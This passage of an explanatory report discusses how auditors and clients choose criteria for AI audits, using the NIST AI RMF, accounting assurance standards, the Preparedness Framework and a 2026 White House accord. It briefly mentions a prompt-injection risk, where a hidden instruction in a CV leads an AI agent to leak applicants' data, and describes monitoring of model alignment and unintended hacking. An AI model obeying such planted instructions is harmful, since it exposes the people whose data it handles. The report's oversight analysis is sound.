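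| MEASURE 2.11 plus a minimum of 0.80 | Auditor and client together | Not met |
| MEASURE 2.11 plus a minimum of 0.70 | The client, in its own policy | Met |

Auditing against the bare subcategory can also rank two companies in the wrong order. Suppose a rival's tool has a ratio of 0.95, but the rival has never calculated it. The rival fails MEASURE 2.11, while the company that measured 0.75 and filed the report passes. Failing the rival is partly justified, because a company that doesn't measure bias won't notice when it gets worse. But the verdicts would mislead an employer choosing between the two tools.

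The client's threshold of 0.70 is harder to judge. If the company adopted it after seeing the ratio, the threshold is biased and the auditor should reject it. If the board instead approved it a year earlier and recorded it under MAP 1.5, the company did what NIST advises, and the auditor can object only that 0.70 is not "reasonable". NIST gives no method for settling that, so the auditor would have to argue from employment law, what similar companies do, or what the employers who will read the report need to know.

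The MANAGE function doesn't require the company to correct a poor result either. Under MANAGE 1.3, the company develops and documents a response to each high-priority risk, and NIST lists "accepting" the risk among the options. The company could write, "We have noted the ratio of 0.75 and accept it," and satisfy this subcategory too. An auditor who wants a poor result to have consequences needs to add another criterion, such as requiring the company to investigate within 30 days whenever the monthly ratio falls below 0.80.

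### The revision of the framework

NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, states that version 1.0 "is being revised". The agency had originally promised a formal review by 2028, but the White House brought the revision forward in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A note above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) states that the plan told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

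In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its coming work, but it had not released the revision by early December. Some vendors advertise services for a "version 1.1" or a "draft 2.0". Neither appears on NIST's own pages, so an auditor whose client claims to follow one should ask to see the document.

It is hard to predict how much the content will change. The terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in version 1.0. The clearest target is GOVERN 3, a category on "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", along with its subcategory on decisions by diverse teams. MAP 1.2, which mentions demographic diversity, is another likely candidate. MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of AI models, a topic close to climate change. The instruction does not mention bias testing, so MEASURE 2.11 may stay unchanged. However, NIST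 may rewrite the framework's explanation of fairness, which is partly in terms of "equality and equity".

The vocabulary could change too. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed the government to use the term "super intelligence", and NIST has already renamed its AI programme accordingly, though it still lists a contact address for an AI RMF team. A new name alone would not alter any criterion. But if NIST also changed the definition of the systems the framework covers, an auditor would have to check that the new definition still included ordinary systems such as CV-screening tools.

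NIST is also developing a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined it in April 2026 in a concept note for NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. They want the profile to help operators tell suppliers what they require of an AI system, such as predictable behaviour and safe failure. They also promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps", which is closer to the language of audit criteria than most of the framework, but they have not yet set any requirements or limits. On the page announcing the project, *Concept Note*, NIST invited operators and suppliers to join a group that will give feedback as the work proceeds.

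The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST discussed at a workshop in January 2026, has a similar name to these documents but is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. An audit against it would therefore cover security, but not normally issues such as bias in hiring.

### What a new version does to an audit

If an auditor found in May 2026 that a company met 30 subcategories of version 1.0, that finding will still be true of that date and version after NIST publishes a new version. But if the report cites only "the NIST AI RMF", a customer who reads it in 2027 may look up MEASURE 2.11 in the new edition and find a different outcome under that number, or none at all. An auditor can avoid this by naming the version and printing each criterion in full. The auditor should also keep a dated copy of the Playbook, because NIST planned to work comments into it twice a year.

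If NIST deletes a passage, auditors can no longer present a test based on it as NIST's advice. Suppose an audit in 2026 used GOVERN 3.1 to check that people from outside engineering had reviewed the screening tool before its release. If NIST drops that subcategory, the parties can keep the test, because they are free to use their own criteria, but a client who disliked it will find it easier to argue for leaving it out.

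A change in the middle of an audit is harder to handle. If the audit covers January to June and NIST publishes the new version in April, the company could not have followed it in February. The sensible course is to finish under the version that applied at the start and adopt the new one for the next period. If the company wants to show progress from one year to the next, the auditor could apply both sets of criteria once, so that readers can tell whether a better result came from the tool or from an easier test. Writing precise criteria of one's own also helps here, because the ratio of 0.75 would still apply after the change as long as the parties kept the same metric.

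### Scoring a company against the framework

The framework has only a loose version of the progress score that some users want. A company describes how it manages AI risk now in a Current Profile and how it would like to manage it in a Target Profile. The gaps between the two become a list of things to fix. An auditor could check whether the Current Profile is accurate, but the company also writes the Target Profile, so a short list of gaps may only mean that it set a low target.

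*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan et al., 2024) proposes a maturity model, which grades how well an organisation has developed its practices. The model consists of a questionnaire based on the NIST framework, along with guidelines for scoring the answers. The evaluator rates individual statements, for example that the company checks its AI for bias and records what it finds. To save time, the evaluator can instead give one score to a whole topic, such as measuring risk, as long as the score reflects how much of the topic the company covers.

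That shortcut can hide large differences. Suppose an evaluator rates the screening company 5 out of 5 for its work on bias and 1 out of 5 for its work on security. A customer who saw only a single score of 3 for the topic would think both were mediocre, and would not learn that nobody had tested the tool's security properly.

The model also grades "robustness", using ideas from the "implementation tiers" in NIST's older privacy and cybersecurity frameworks, which the AI RMF lacks. At the "partial" level, an organisation handles risk case by case and sometimes in reaction to events. At the "informed" level, it assesses risks but does not usually follow the same method each time. At the "repeatable" level, it has defined procedures, carries them out as intended and reviews them.

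A company that compares the screening tool's results for men and women only after a customer complains would be at the partial level. One that ran a single comparison before launch would be at the informed level, and one that follows a written procedure every month would be at the repeatable level. All three companies' tools could have a ratio of 0.75. A company could even rise from the first level to the third while its tool's ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.75, because the level depends on how the company works, not on how the tool treats applicants.

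Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves "a great degree of personal judgment", so two careful evaluators could disagree by a full level. This matters little if a company wants to find its own weak spots and has the same person score it each year, but much more if the company publishes the score or a customer uses it to compare suppliers.

More recent work has focused on matching the framework to lists of specific controls. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026), released in March, links each part of the AI RMF to controls in the publisher's large catalogue and scores the strength of each link. GOVERN 1, for example, has a link of strength 10 to a control that covers it entirely and links of strength 8 to two that overlap with it. *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026), from the same publisher, does the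 same for the Generative AI Profile.

Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, compared a separate set of controls with all of the framework's 72 subcategories and judged that the controls met 47 directly and 25 in part. The comparison is the work of one person, who drafted it with the help of AI in November 2026 and reviewed it the next day.

These mappings are useful to an auditor because a control such as "the company reviews the inventory every quarter" is much easier to test than an outcome. Their numbers are not grades for any company, though they are easy to misread that way. A 10 from the Secure Controls Framework means that two passages match well, and Saxton's 47 out of 72 describes a set of controls on paper.

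### Does the framework supply suitable criteria?

Accountants may be able to use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as audit criteria, because the IAASB presumes that "established" criteria are suitable, and these can include documents from recognised expert bodies. The presumption requires a transparent development process, and version 1.0 does well on that requirement. But the presumption does not apply if there are signs that the criteria are unsuitable, and NIST's own statements that the framework is not a checklist and sets no risk tolerance look like such signs. An accountant should therefore examine each subcategory before relying on it.

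The framework is strongest on relevance. Its subcategories cover most of what a buyer of an AI system would want to know about, including security, privacy, bias, human oversight and the company's response when something goes wrong. The full framework is also broad enough to be complete, but a client's selection from it may not be. If the screening company selects 15 subcategories and leaves out everything on fairness, that selection is incomplete for an employer worried about discrimination.

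Reliability is the main weakness, and it varies a great deal between subcategories. GOVERN 1.6, on the inventory of AI systems, is easy to turn into a test. An auditor could pick out 30 AI services from the company's software bills and check whether each one appears in the inventory. If two are missing, another auditor checking the same 30 would almost certainly find the same two omissions. GOVERN 4.1, on policies and practices that foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset", is harder to judge consistently. One auditor might be satisfied with a training course, while another might want proof that an engineer once delayed a release over a safety concern. MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, lies between these two. Auditors can agree on whether an evaluation exists, but may disagree on whether a one-page comparison counts as one.

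The client did not write the framework, which helps make it a neutral standard. NIST developed version 1.0 in public, and no single company could shape it to fit its own results. For the revision, however, the White House decided in advance which subjects had to go. Supporters would say this removes political content from a technical document, and critics would say it removes risks that some users care about. An auditor cannot assume that the new text will have the same broad agreement behind it. The more immediate threat to neutrality is still the client's freedom to pick the easiest subcategories and set its own thresholds.

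NIST aimed for plain language that senior executives could follow, and most of the subcategories achieve this. The main exception is the abbreviation TEVV ("test, evaluation, verification, and validation"), used throughout, which a personnel manager would have to look up. More seriously, the plain wording can mislead readers. Someone who sees that a company met the subcategory on "fairness and bias" will probably conclude that the tool is fair.

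Very little of the framework is therefore ready to use as criteria in an audit that gives an opinion on an AI system. More of it could be used to audit whether a company keeps certain records, and nearly all of it is useful as a list of topics to write criteria for.

### Can a company satisfy the framework and still not know whether its system is safe?

One objection to using the framework is that a company could meet every subcategory and still not know whether it should release its system. The framework's wording partly supports this objection. Under MANAGE 1.1, the company determines whether development or deployment should proceed, so a company that made and recorded the wrong decision would satisfy it. NIST also acknowledged in 2023 that it had not yet evaluated how well the framework works, including whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy.

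The objection is too strong in one respect. Under MEASURE 2.6, the company does more than keep records; it shows that the system is safe, can fail safely, and leaves a remaining risk within the company's tolerance. NIST also says in the framework that development and deployment should stop when the risk is unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. A company that ignored clear evidence of serious harm could not honestly claim to follow this advice. In less extreme cases, however, "safe" still depends on the tolerance that the company has set for itself.

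Defenders of the framework can reply that NIST never meant it to be used alone. Users can write a profile that adapts it to a particular use, taking account of the law and the acceptable level of risk, and NIST gives a hiring profile as an example. A hiring profile could contain the minimum ratio of 0.80, the rule for unreadable files and a deadline for investigating poor results. An employer would then know much more about whether to use the screening tool than it could learn from the subcategories alone.

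This reply works well if the harm is measurable and people broadly agree on a limit. It also depends on who writes the profile. If the screening company writes its own, it may keep the limit of 0.70 and only make it look more official. A profile written jointly by employers, applicants' groups and software companies would carry more weight, although NIST prescribes neither a template for profiles nor a procedure for approving them. Even an official profile need not contain limits. The Generative AI Profile proposes actions and lets organisations choose the ones that suit them.

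The reply is weaker for harms that are rare, severe or hard to measure. A selection rate, for example, does not show how likely a hidden instruction in a CV is to make an AI agent send out every applicant's personal details. Under MEASURE 1.1 the company documents the risks it cannot measure, and under MEASURE 3.2 it considers other ways of tracking them. Both are sensible, but neither gives an auditor a basis for saying that the system is safe enough. NIST accepts that where people cannot yet settle how much risk to tolerate, a risk management framework may not be ready for use.

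Better measurement methods would help with some of these risks. During 2026 NIST consulted on draft guidelines for automated AI evaluations, and later on TEVV-Athlon, a framework for evaluating AI systems. If auditors adopt such methods, two auditors testing the same system should get more similar results, though someone would still have to decide which results are acceptable.

Audit results can also depend on where and how a company uses the system. The seller's auditor may have tested the screening tool at a cut-off score that forwards 40 per cent of men and 32 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.80. An employer with many applications might raise the cut-off until the tool forwards 10 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women, and the ratio would drop to 0.50. The seller's audit would still be accurate for the cut-off tested, but the employer would need its own test, or a criterion in the seller's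 audit that covered the full range of cut-offs.

On balance, the objection holds for the framework alone, but the reply is right about what an auditor can build with it. Once the auditor and the client add thresholds, whether the company passes depends on those thresholds. A report that credits the whole result to "the NIST AI RMF" uses NIST's authority to support choices that NIST did not make. It should state which criteria come from the framework and which the auditor and the client added.

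## How do auditor and client agree on the criteria?

The auditor and client negotiate the criteria before testing starts and write them into the engagement terms, the contract for the audit. Accountants have less freedom than other auditors because ISAE 3000 and the US attestation standards require them to reject unsuitable criteria and sometimes to limit who may use the report. Even so, a client can push for criteria it already knows it meets.

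Neither ISAE 3000 nor the AICPA's attestation standards are about to change much for AI. The IAASB has a new standard for sustainability reports, but the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that ISAE 3000 remains in use for other non-financial subjects. In the United States, the AICPA proposed revisions to its attestation standards in February 2026. If it adopts them, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). The consultation closed in June with 23 responses, as the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) records.

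### Who will use the report, and what it covers

The auditor first asks who will rely on the report and what they will decide with it. Employers will use the report to decide whether to buy the applicant-screening tool, so they need to know about discrimination. An insurer covering the software company would care more about security. The IAASB also wants the auditor to consider whether the report will reach more people than planned. If the company publishes the report on its website, rejected applicants will read it too, and criteria chosen for personnel managers may mislead them.

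How large an error must be to matter also depends on the intended users. IAASB treats an error as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the users' decisions, and the auditor may assume that they know the subject reasonably well and will read the report with some care. Two miscounted applications out of 800 would matter to an employer only if they moved the tool across its threshold.

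The auditor and client next settle the subject matter and who measures it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) defines two arrangements. In an attestation engagement, the company calculates its own selection rates and the auditor checks them, while in a direct engagement the auditor calculates them. A company that calculates its own rates needs written rules beforehand, including details such as what counts as a rejected application.

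Clients often want an audit to cover only part of what they do, which is legitimate and cheaper. Suppose the screening company proposes auditing its tool only for warehouse jobs, although employers also use it to hire engineers. The IAASB suggests that the auditor consider whether the client is leaving out something more significant with a less favourable result. If the company's own figures for engineers are much worse, a clean report on warehouse jobs would be accurate but would still mislead employers.

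A client can also narrow the audit by restricting the evidence. If the company withholds the decision log and the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion without it, ISAE 3000 forbids accepting the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires the auditor to accept.

### From a reference standard to a list of criteria

The IAASB lets the auditor and client choose almost any reference standard, including laws, scholarly articles, commercial products and criteria written for a single audit. The auditor has to check other criteria more than established ones, because only established criteria are initially presumed suitable.

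The client may be formally responsible for choosing the criteria. Under AT-C 206, AICPA's section on direct examinations, the engagement letter must state that the company under audit, or whoever hired the auditor, is responsible for selecting the criteria and determining that they are suitable (*Providing flexibility to CPAs*, from MNCPA, the Minnesota society of accountants). The auditor still has to make an independent judgement. An older rule from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, allows accountants to do the work only if they have reason to believe that the criteria are "suitable and available to users" (PCAOB's *AT Section 9101*).

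Few audits use the whole of a standard, so the parties go through it and decide which parts to include. Their reasons are more informative than the list of included parts. The screening company might leave out the NIST subcategory on environmental impact because no employer will base a purchase on it, and an auditor could accept that. The company might also leave out the subcategory on security because "our engineers are satisfied that the tool is secure". That isn't a valid reason, because the audit ought to test whether the engineers are right. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant can accept an engagement only if it has a "rational purpose", and exclusions and the reasons for them are among the things the accountant weighs in deciding whether it does. The standard doesn't require anyone to publish the reasons.

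For each part of the standard they keep, the parties add any metric and threshold it lacks, such as the minimum selection-rate ratio of 0.80. Recording where each number came from helps later readers, since a limit taken from employment law deserves more weight than one proposed by the client's sales department. The parties should also decide at this point how individual results combine into an overall conclusion, because a rule such as "any failure on discrimination means an adverse conclusion" is much easier to agree on early than months later.

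The auditor then checks the finished list for the five qualities of suitable criteria. Two team members can test reliability by applying a draft criterion to the same ten cases without conferring. If they disagree on four of them, the wording needs more work.

The IAASB considers criteria written for a single engagement unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its intended users. It also considers it desirable for those users or the client to acknowledge that the criteria fit the users' purposes. An acknowledgement from the client alone is weak evidence, because the client wants the report. If the criteria are unsuitable and the client won't change them, the accountant has to refuse the engagement. If a law requires the accountant to proceed anyway, the report must not mention ISAE 3000.

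### The engagement terms and later changes

ISAE 3000 requires the auditor and client to set out the terms in sufficient detail in an engagement letter or another written agreement, and the IAASB recommends doing so before work begins. For an AI audit, the agreement should at least include every criterion in full, the versions of the standard and the system, the period covered and who will receive the report.

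The auditor should leave the detailed test plan out of the letter. The IAASB warns that discussing the nature and timing of procedures with the client can make the procedures too predictable. The screening company should know that its log has to match what the tool does, but not which 60 applications the auditor will rerun or in which week.

Once work has started, an accountant may not agree to change the terms without a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence collected before the change. IAASB's examples of a good reason include a misunderstanding about the kind of engagement and a change in what the intended users need. A large employer's request for a comparison by age would therefore justify a change. A disappointing ratio does not justify lowering the threshold, and having records too poor for reasonable assurance does not justify switching to limited assurance.

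An accountant may discover during the audit that a criterion biases the result. If the bias is large and affects the whole report, IAASB considers an adverse conclusion appropriate for an accountant who stays on the job. For repeat audits, the accountant has to reconsider the terms each time, which gives both sides a regular opportunity to raise a threshold or add a risk without doing so mid-test.

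### How readers see the criteria, and when a report is restricted

Readers can't interpret "the tool met the criteria" without seeing the criteria. The IAASB accepts criteria that are public, that appear in the client's statement or the auditor's report, or that everyone already understands, such as measuring time in hours. Anyone can download the NIST framework, but the thresholds that the parties added exist only in their engagement letter, so the report should include them.

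The parties may want to keep some criteria private. For example, a contract between the software company and one employer might set a minimum ratio that neither wants competitors to know. In that case, ISAE 3000 requires a statement that the criteria are not generally available, and the accountant may add that the report is meant only for those two companies.

American rules are stricter and require accountants to restrict a report to named parties when only those parties can see the criteria, or when the criteria are appropriate only for people who helped write them or can be presumed to understand them. CPA Academy, a training provider, gives private criteria as its example of when an examination report needs an alert restricting its use. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, accountants should also restrict the report if they have not obtained a written assertion about whether the subject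 matter meets the criteria.

Under PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the auditor and the named parties in an agreed-upon procedures engagement agree on the criteria for findings, and only those parties may use the report. AICPA dropped the automatic restriction on use from its own version in 2021, so readers now have to check which rules the auditor followed.

A restriction on the report is a problem for a company that wants to show it to every potential customer, so the company has a commercial reason to choose public criteria that outsiders can understand. This is one of the few places where the rules encourage a client to be more open.

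### The criterion audit

Accounting rules cover how to test criteria for suitability, but not how to write them for an AI system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) proposes a method for writing them, called the criterion audit. It is an independent, external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other framework. The auditor must be able to verify each criterion, and the system complies only if it meets all of them.

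Lam and colleagues set four conditions:

- The criteria are standardised and public.
- The purpose is to establish compliance with a particular framework, or give assurance about it, which keeps the audit narrow enough to compare with others.
- The auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and answer to professional standards.
- The results are public, at least in part, so that the company can protect security details and trade secrets.

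The audit has five stages. In the first, target scoping, the auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. In the third stage, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, such as by watching the company's engineers rerun a bias calculation. The auditor then publishes a report that gives the result on each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may read the report before publication, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions. The final stage is certification of the outcome.

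Lam and colleagues use New York City's Local Law 144 to show how to derive criteria. The law requires impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most favoured group. To calculate one, a company has to define the tool, pick a dataset, decide which groups it can compare and say what counts as a positive outcome. Each decision can change the ratio. For example, a tool might look fair if the company counts interviews as the positive outcome but unfair if it counts job offers. Lam and colleagues therefore turn each decision into a criterion, with sub-criteria that require the company to justify its choice.

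The auditors then add criteria on governance and risk assessment that go beyond the law, drawing on research and their experience. They add them because they think much of the harm doesn't show up in figures alone.

| Part of the audit | Number of criteria | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 8 | The company defines positive and negative outcomes | The law's required analysis |
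| Governance | 3 | Someone is accountable for the risk of disparate impact, and evidence shows that they do the job | Added by the auditors |
| Risk assessment | 3 | The company has identified the relevant risks of bias | Added by the auditors |

The additions can also improve the figures. Suppose the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. The auditor can then ask whether the company's metric accounts for page position, because a ratio based on who appears anywhere in the list would miss differences in who appears on the first page.

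The method removes much of the negotiation, since every client faces the same 14 criteria. But Lam and colleagues all worked for BABL AI, the auditing firm that wrote the criteria and had used the framework in paid audits since 2022. A rival firm could write a shorter list covering only what the law requires. None of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, and neither does New York's law. A company can comply with the law by having the audit and publishing a summary, whatever the result. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that if a law requires too little, an audit based on it will too.

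### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Where no law supplies a starting point, an auditor could use a ready-made rubric of good practice, such as the one Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built at Carnegie Mellon University and present in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "assurance" differently from accountants. For them, it covers both how a company builds a system and what the system does, continues throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement, while an "audit" mostly looks for failures afterwards.

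Their framework has four parts. A responsibility matrix shows who should do what at each stage of a project, from the first business case to monitoring. An interview protocol lists questions for each of those people. The assessor then uses a "maturity matrix" of best practices to judge the process and its results, and writes recommendations in a standard report template.

The researchers tried the framework on two working systems. One tags business documents in a large private company, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, comprehensive, usable in different organisations and effective at finding problems specific to each system.

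This test is limited, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge when they call for larger and longer studies. The framework's designers also ran both pilots, and the experts judged how usable and effective it seemed. Still, few AI evaluation methods have been tried on real systems.

For choosing criteria, the main difference from the criterion audit is how a client can use the result. Lam and colleagues want an outcome such as pass or fail, which a customer or regulator can act on. A list of recommendations is more useful to the developers but less useful to an employer deciding whether to buy. Kim and colleagues also concluded from the pilots and interviews that future versions need flexibility in how assessors carry out the work. That is sensible, but it gives the client more to bargain over.

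### How auditors at one Dutch firm chose their questions

Little research describes how auditors and clients settle AI criteria in practice. Sewandono (2023) interviewed three AI auditors at a Big Four accounting firm in the Netherlands for *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. One had five years of relevant experience and the others had two each. Each had worked on about three AI assurance engagements, so the interviews cover very little practice. They also took place before the EU's AI Act was final.

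Clients bought audits mainly to manage their reputation and relations with stakeholders, and less to improve the system. One private client wanted to avoid an incident like one in the United States. Public bodies, whose algorithms had come under heavy scrutiny in the Netherlands, wanted to be ready for questions. Clients concerned with reputation and stakeholders care a great deal about having a report and who signed it, and two of the auditors said their firm's name added value.

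The auditors first worked out with the client which regulations and industry risks were relevant. They then collected questions from published frameworks on the themes they had agreed on with the client, and adapted the questions to the industry where necessary. The client had to supply evidence for each question.

When combining the questions, two of the auditors found it hard to tell which ones were relevant to a particular client, and the third had difficulty making a single coherent list. Sewandono's own survey of 14 frameworks, which contain 595 questions in total, shows why. In a framework based on environmental and social reporting, 23 per cent of the questions dealt with indirect environmental effects. In another, organised around how much access the auditor has to the system, none did. An auditor who draws on both has to decide, without help from either, whether the environment matters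 for this client.

Sewandono merged the frameworks into one list under seven themes and let the people affected by a system choose among the themes. He tried this on Public Eye, which the city of Amsterdam uses to monitor crowds. In one afternoon he asked 20 people at a site with its cameras to rank seven cards, one for each theme. The resulting list of questions covered privacy, transparency and fairness.

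This gives a say to people who normally have none in an audit. But while visitors can judge whether they mind a camera, they can't easily tell whether the software miscounts a dangerous crowd, and technical robustness was among the themes that dropped out. An auditor could fix this by using the ranking only to add topics.

Sewandono also stopped the trial once he had the list of questions, before carrying out the audit, because the city wanted some control over which findings would be published.

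### What a paying client can bargain for

A company can get a favourable report without deceiving anyone by choosing an auditor whose criteria it can meet. Suppose the screening company receives proposals from two firms, and either firm's report would name the NIST framework. The first firm would require a minimum ratio of 0.80 for every type of job. The second would check only that the company has evaluated fairness for warehouse jobs and documented the result, at half the price. The company already knows its ratio is 0.75, so it hires the second firm, which does honest work and issues a clean report.

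Accountants use the term "opinion shopping" for a client's search for a more agreeable auditor. Lam and colleagues argue that little prevents it in AI auditing and that auditors have a reason to make their audits easy to pass. They add that an auditor that adopts stricter independence rules than New York's law requires may lose business to one that does the minimum. Lam and colleagues were competing in that market, so they had an interest in making this argument but also first-hand knowledge of the problem.

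Several things may limit the problem. A Big Four firm would damage a valuable reputation if it approved a tool that later caused a scandal. Large employers can refuse to accept a weak report. The client also usually knows its system better than the auditor does, and some of its objections to a criterion will be right. But these restraints work best when readers look closely at the criteria, and a company that buys an audit to improve its reputation may expect that most readers will not.

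The best evidence on client-paid auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to have regular audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy.

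Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report a non-compliant plant as compliant. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeat measurements.

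In Gujarat the law fixed the pollution limits, so an auditor who wanted to please a client had to report a false number. An AI auditor can please a client with true numbers by agreeing to a more lenient threshold, and repeating the measurements would not expose this. The trial did not test how often auditors agree to lenient criteria when they are free to do so. But many of the Gujarat auditors were willing to report false numbers, which is plainly worse, so it is hard to believe that professional honesty alone will keep AI auditors from accepting lenient criteria.

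### Safeguards against easy criteria

The parties can publish dated criteria before testing begins, so that readers can see that nobody changed the threshold after the auditor found 0.75. This gives limited protection because the client has often run the tests already and knows the results. The auditor can ask for all earlier test results before agreeing to a threshold, or apply the threshold to a future period. Publication also makes the criteria easier to game. Lam and colleagues accept that companies could reverse-engineer their criteria but see no immediate cause for concern. Keeping the choice of test cases secret reduces the risk.

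Intended users can help choose the criteria. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if they do, and asks the auditor to consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias there is in applying them. Three or four large employers, for example, could review the screening company's list and ask why it leaves out engineers. But employers and applicants have different interests. An employer may be content with a tool that saves time and stays just within the law, so an auditor who wants the criteria to cover harm to applicants needs to ask applicants or a group that represents them.

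The auditor should publish a reason for every excluded criterion. Companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate already explain excluded controls in their statement of applicability, and an auditor using the NIST framework could add a similar table to the report. Readers could then see, for example, that security was excluded at the client's request.

None of this stops a client from rejecting a strict auditor without disclosing it. Listed companies in the United States must disclose a change of financial auditor, including certain disagreements with the old one. An AI auditor could ask for a similar disclosure in the engagement letter, covering any firm that in the past two years declined to audit the same system or proposed stricter criteria, and include the answer in the report.

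## What happens when the client's own commitments are the test?

An auditor and client can avoid much of this bargaining if the auditor tests the client against promises it has already published. The auditor collects the promises, splits each one into statements that evidence can confirm or contradict, and checks whether the client did what it promised. ISO's auditing guidelines allow criteria of this kind.

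Suppose the seller of the applicant-screening tool says on its website, "We test every new version for bias before release." The auditor needs dated lists of releases and bias tests. They show that of the nine versions released last year, the company tested seven before release, tested another two days after release and never tested the other. It broke its promise twice. If it had tested all nine on time and found a selection-rate ratio of 0.75 every time, it would have kept the promise, because it promised only to test.

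The approach matters most for developers of the most powerful models. Several publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Published standards contain few limits for such risks, so a company's own framework may be the most specific document an auditor can find.

### From a sentence to a set of criteria

In the April 2025 version of its frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that systems reaching its "High" capability level must have "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" in place "before they are deployed". An auditor could examine this promise phrase by phrase.

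| Words in the promise | Can an auditor test them? |
|---|---|
| "High" capability | Partly. OpenAI describes the level for each type of risk, but experts have to judge whether a model has reached it |
| "safeguards" | Yes, as far as their existence goes |
| "sufficiently minimize" | Not without a further definition, because OpenAI gives no figure for how much is enough |
| "severe harm" | The term is clear. OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk of it is much harder to measure |
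| "before they are deployed" | Yes, once the parties agree whether use by OpenAI's own staff counts |

"Sufficiently" causes the same trouble as "appropriate", "robust" and "reasonable", which are common in such documents. An auditor can get around these words by asking who made the judgement, when, and on what evidence. OpenAI's framework helps here, because it gives an internal Safety Advisory Group the job of reviewing safeguards and leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. The auditor might then write four criteria:

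1. Before the release, the company recorded whether the model had reached the High level for each type of risk it tracks.
2. If the model had reached it, a document from before the release lists the safeguards and the risk each one addresses.
3. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed that document and made its recommendation before the release.
4. In a test with 2,000 requests for help with biological weapons, the safeguards blocked at least 98 per cent.

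OpenAI's text supports the first three criteria, but the fourth comes from the auditor. If the safeguards blocked 1,940 requests, or 97 per cent, the company could fairly object that it never promised 98. Without the fourth criterion, though, the audit can only establish that the company considered its safeguards sufficient and reached that view in time. To resolve this, the auditor could ask whether the engineers worked towards an internal target. A target the company set before it knew the results is a better criterion than one invented during the audit.

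The company's promise depends on how it classifies the model. If it places the model just below the High level, it has not promised any of these safeguards, so the auditor should check the classification first.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic (represented by Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk), according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much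 of the wording.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** This team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
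3. **An outside assessment.** The company partners with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the people who run the controls and the internal and external auditors. It receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

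The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but committed to the steps either way.

The accord has no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements either, and that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that never hired an auditor would break a public promise to the president, which might be embarrassing.

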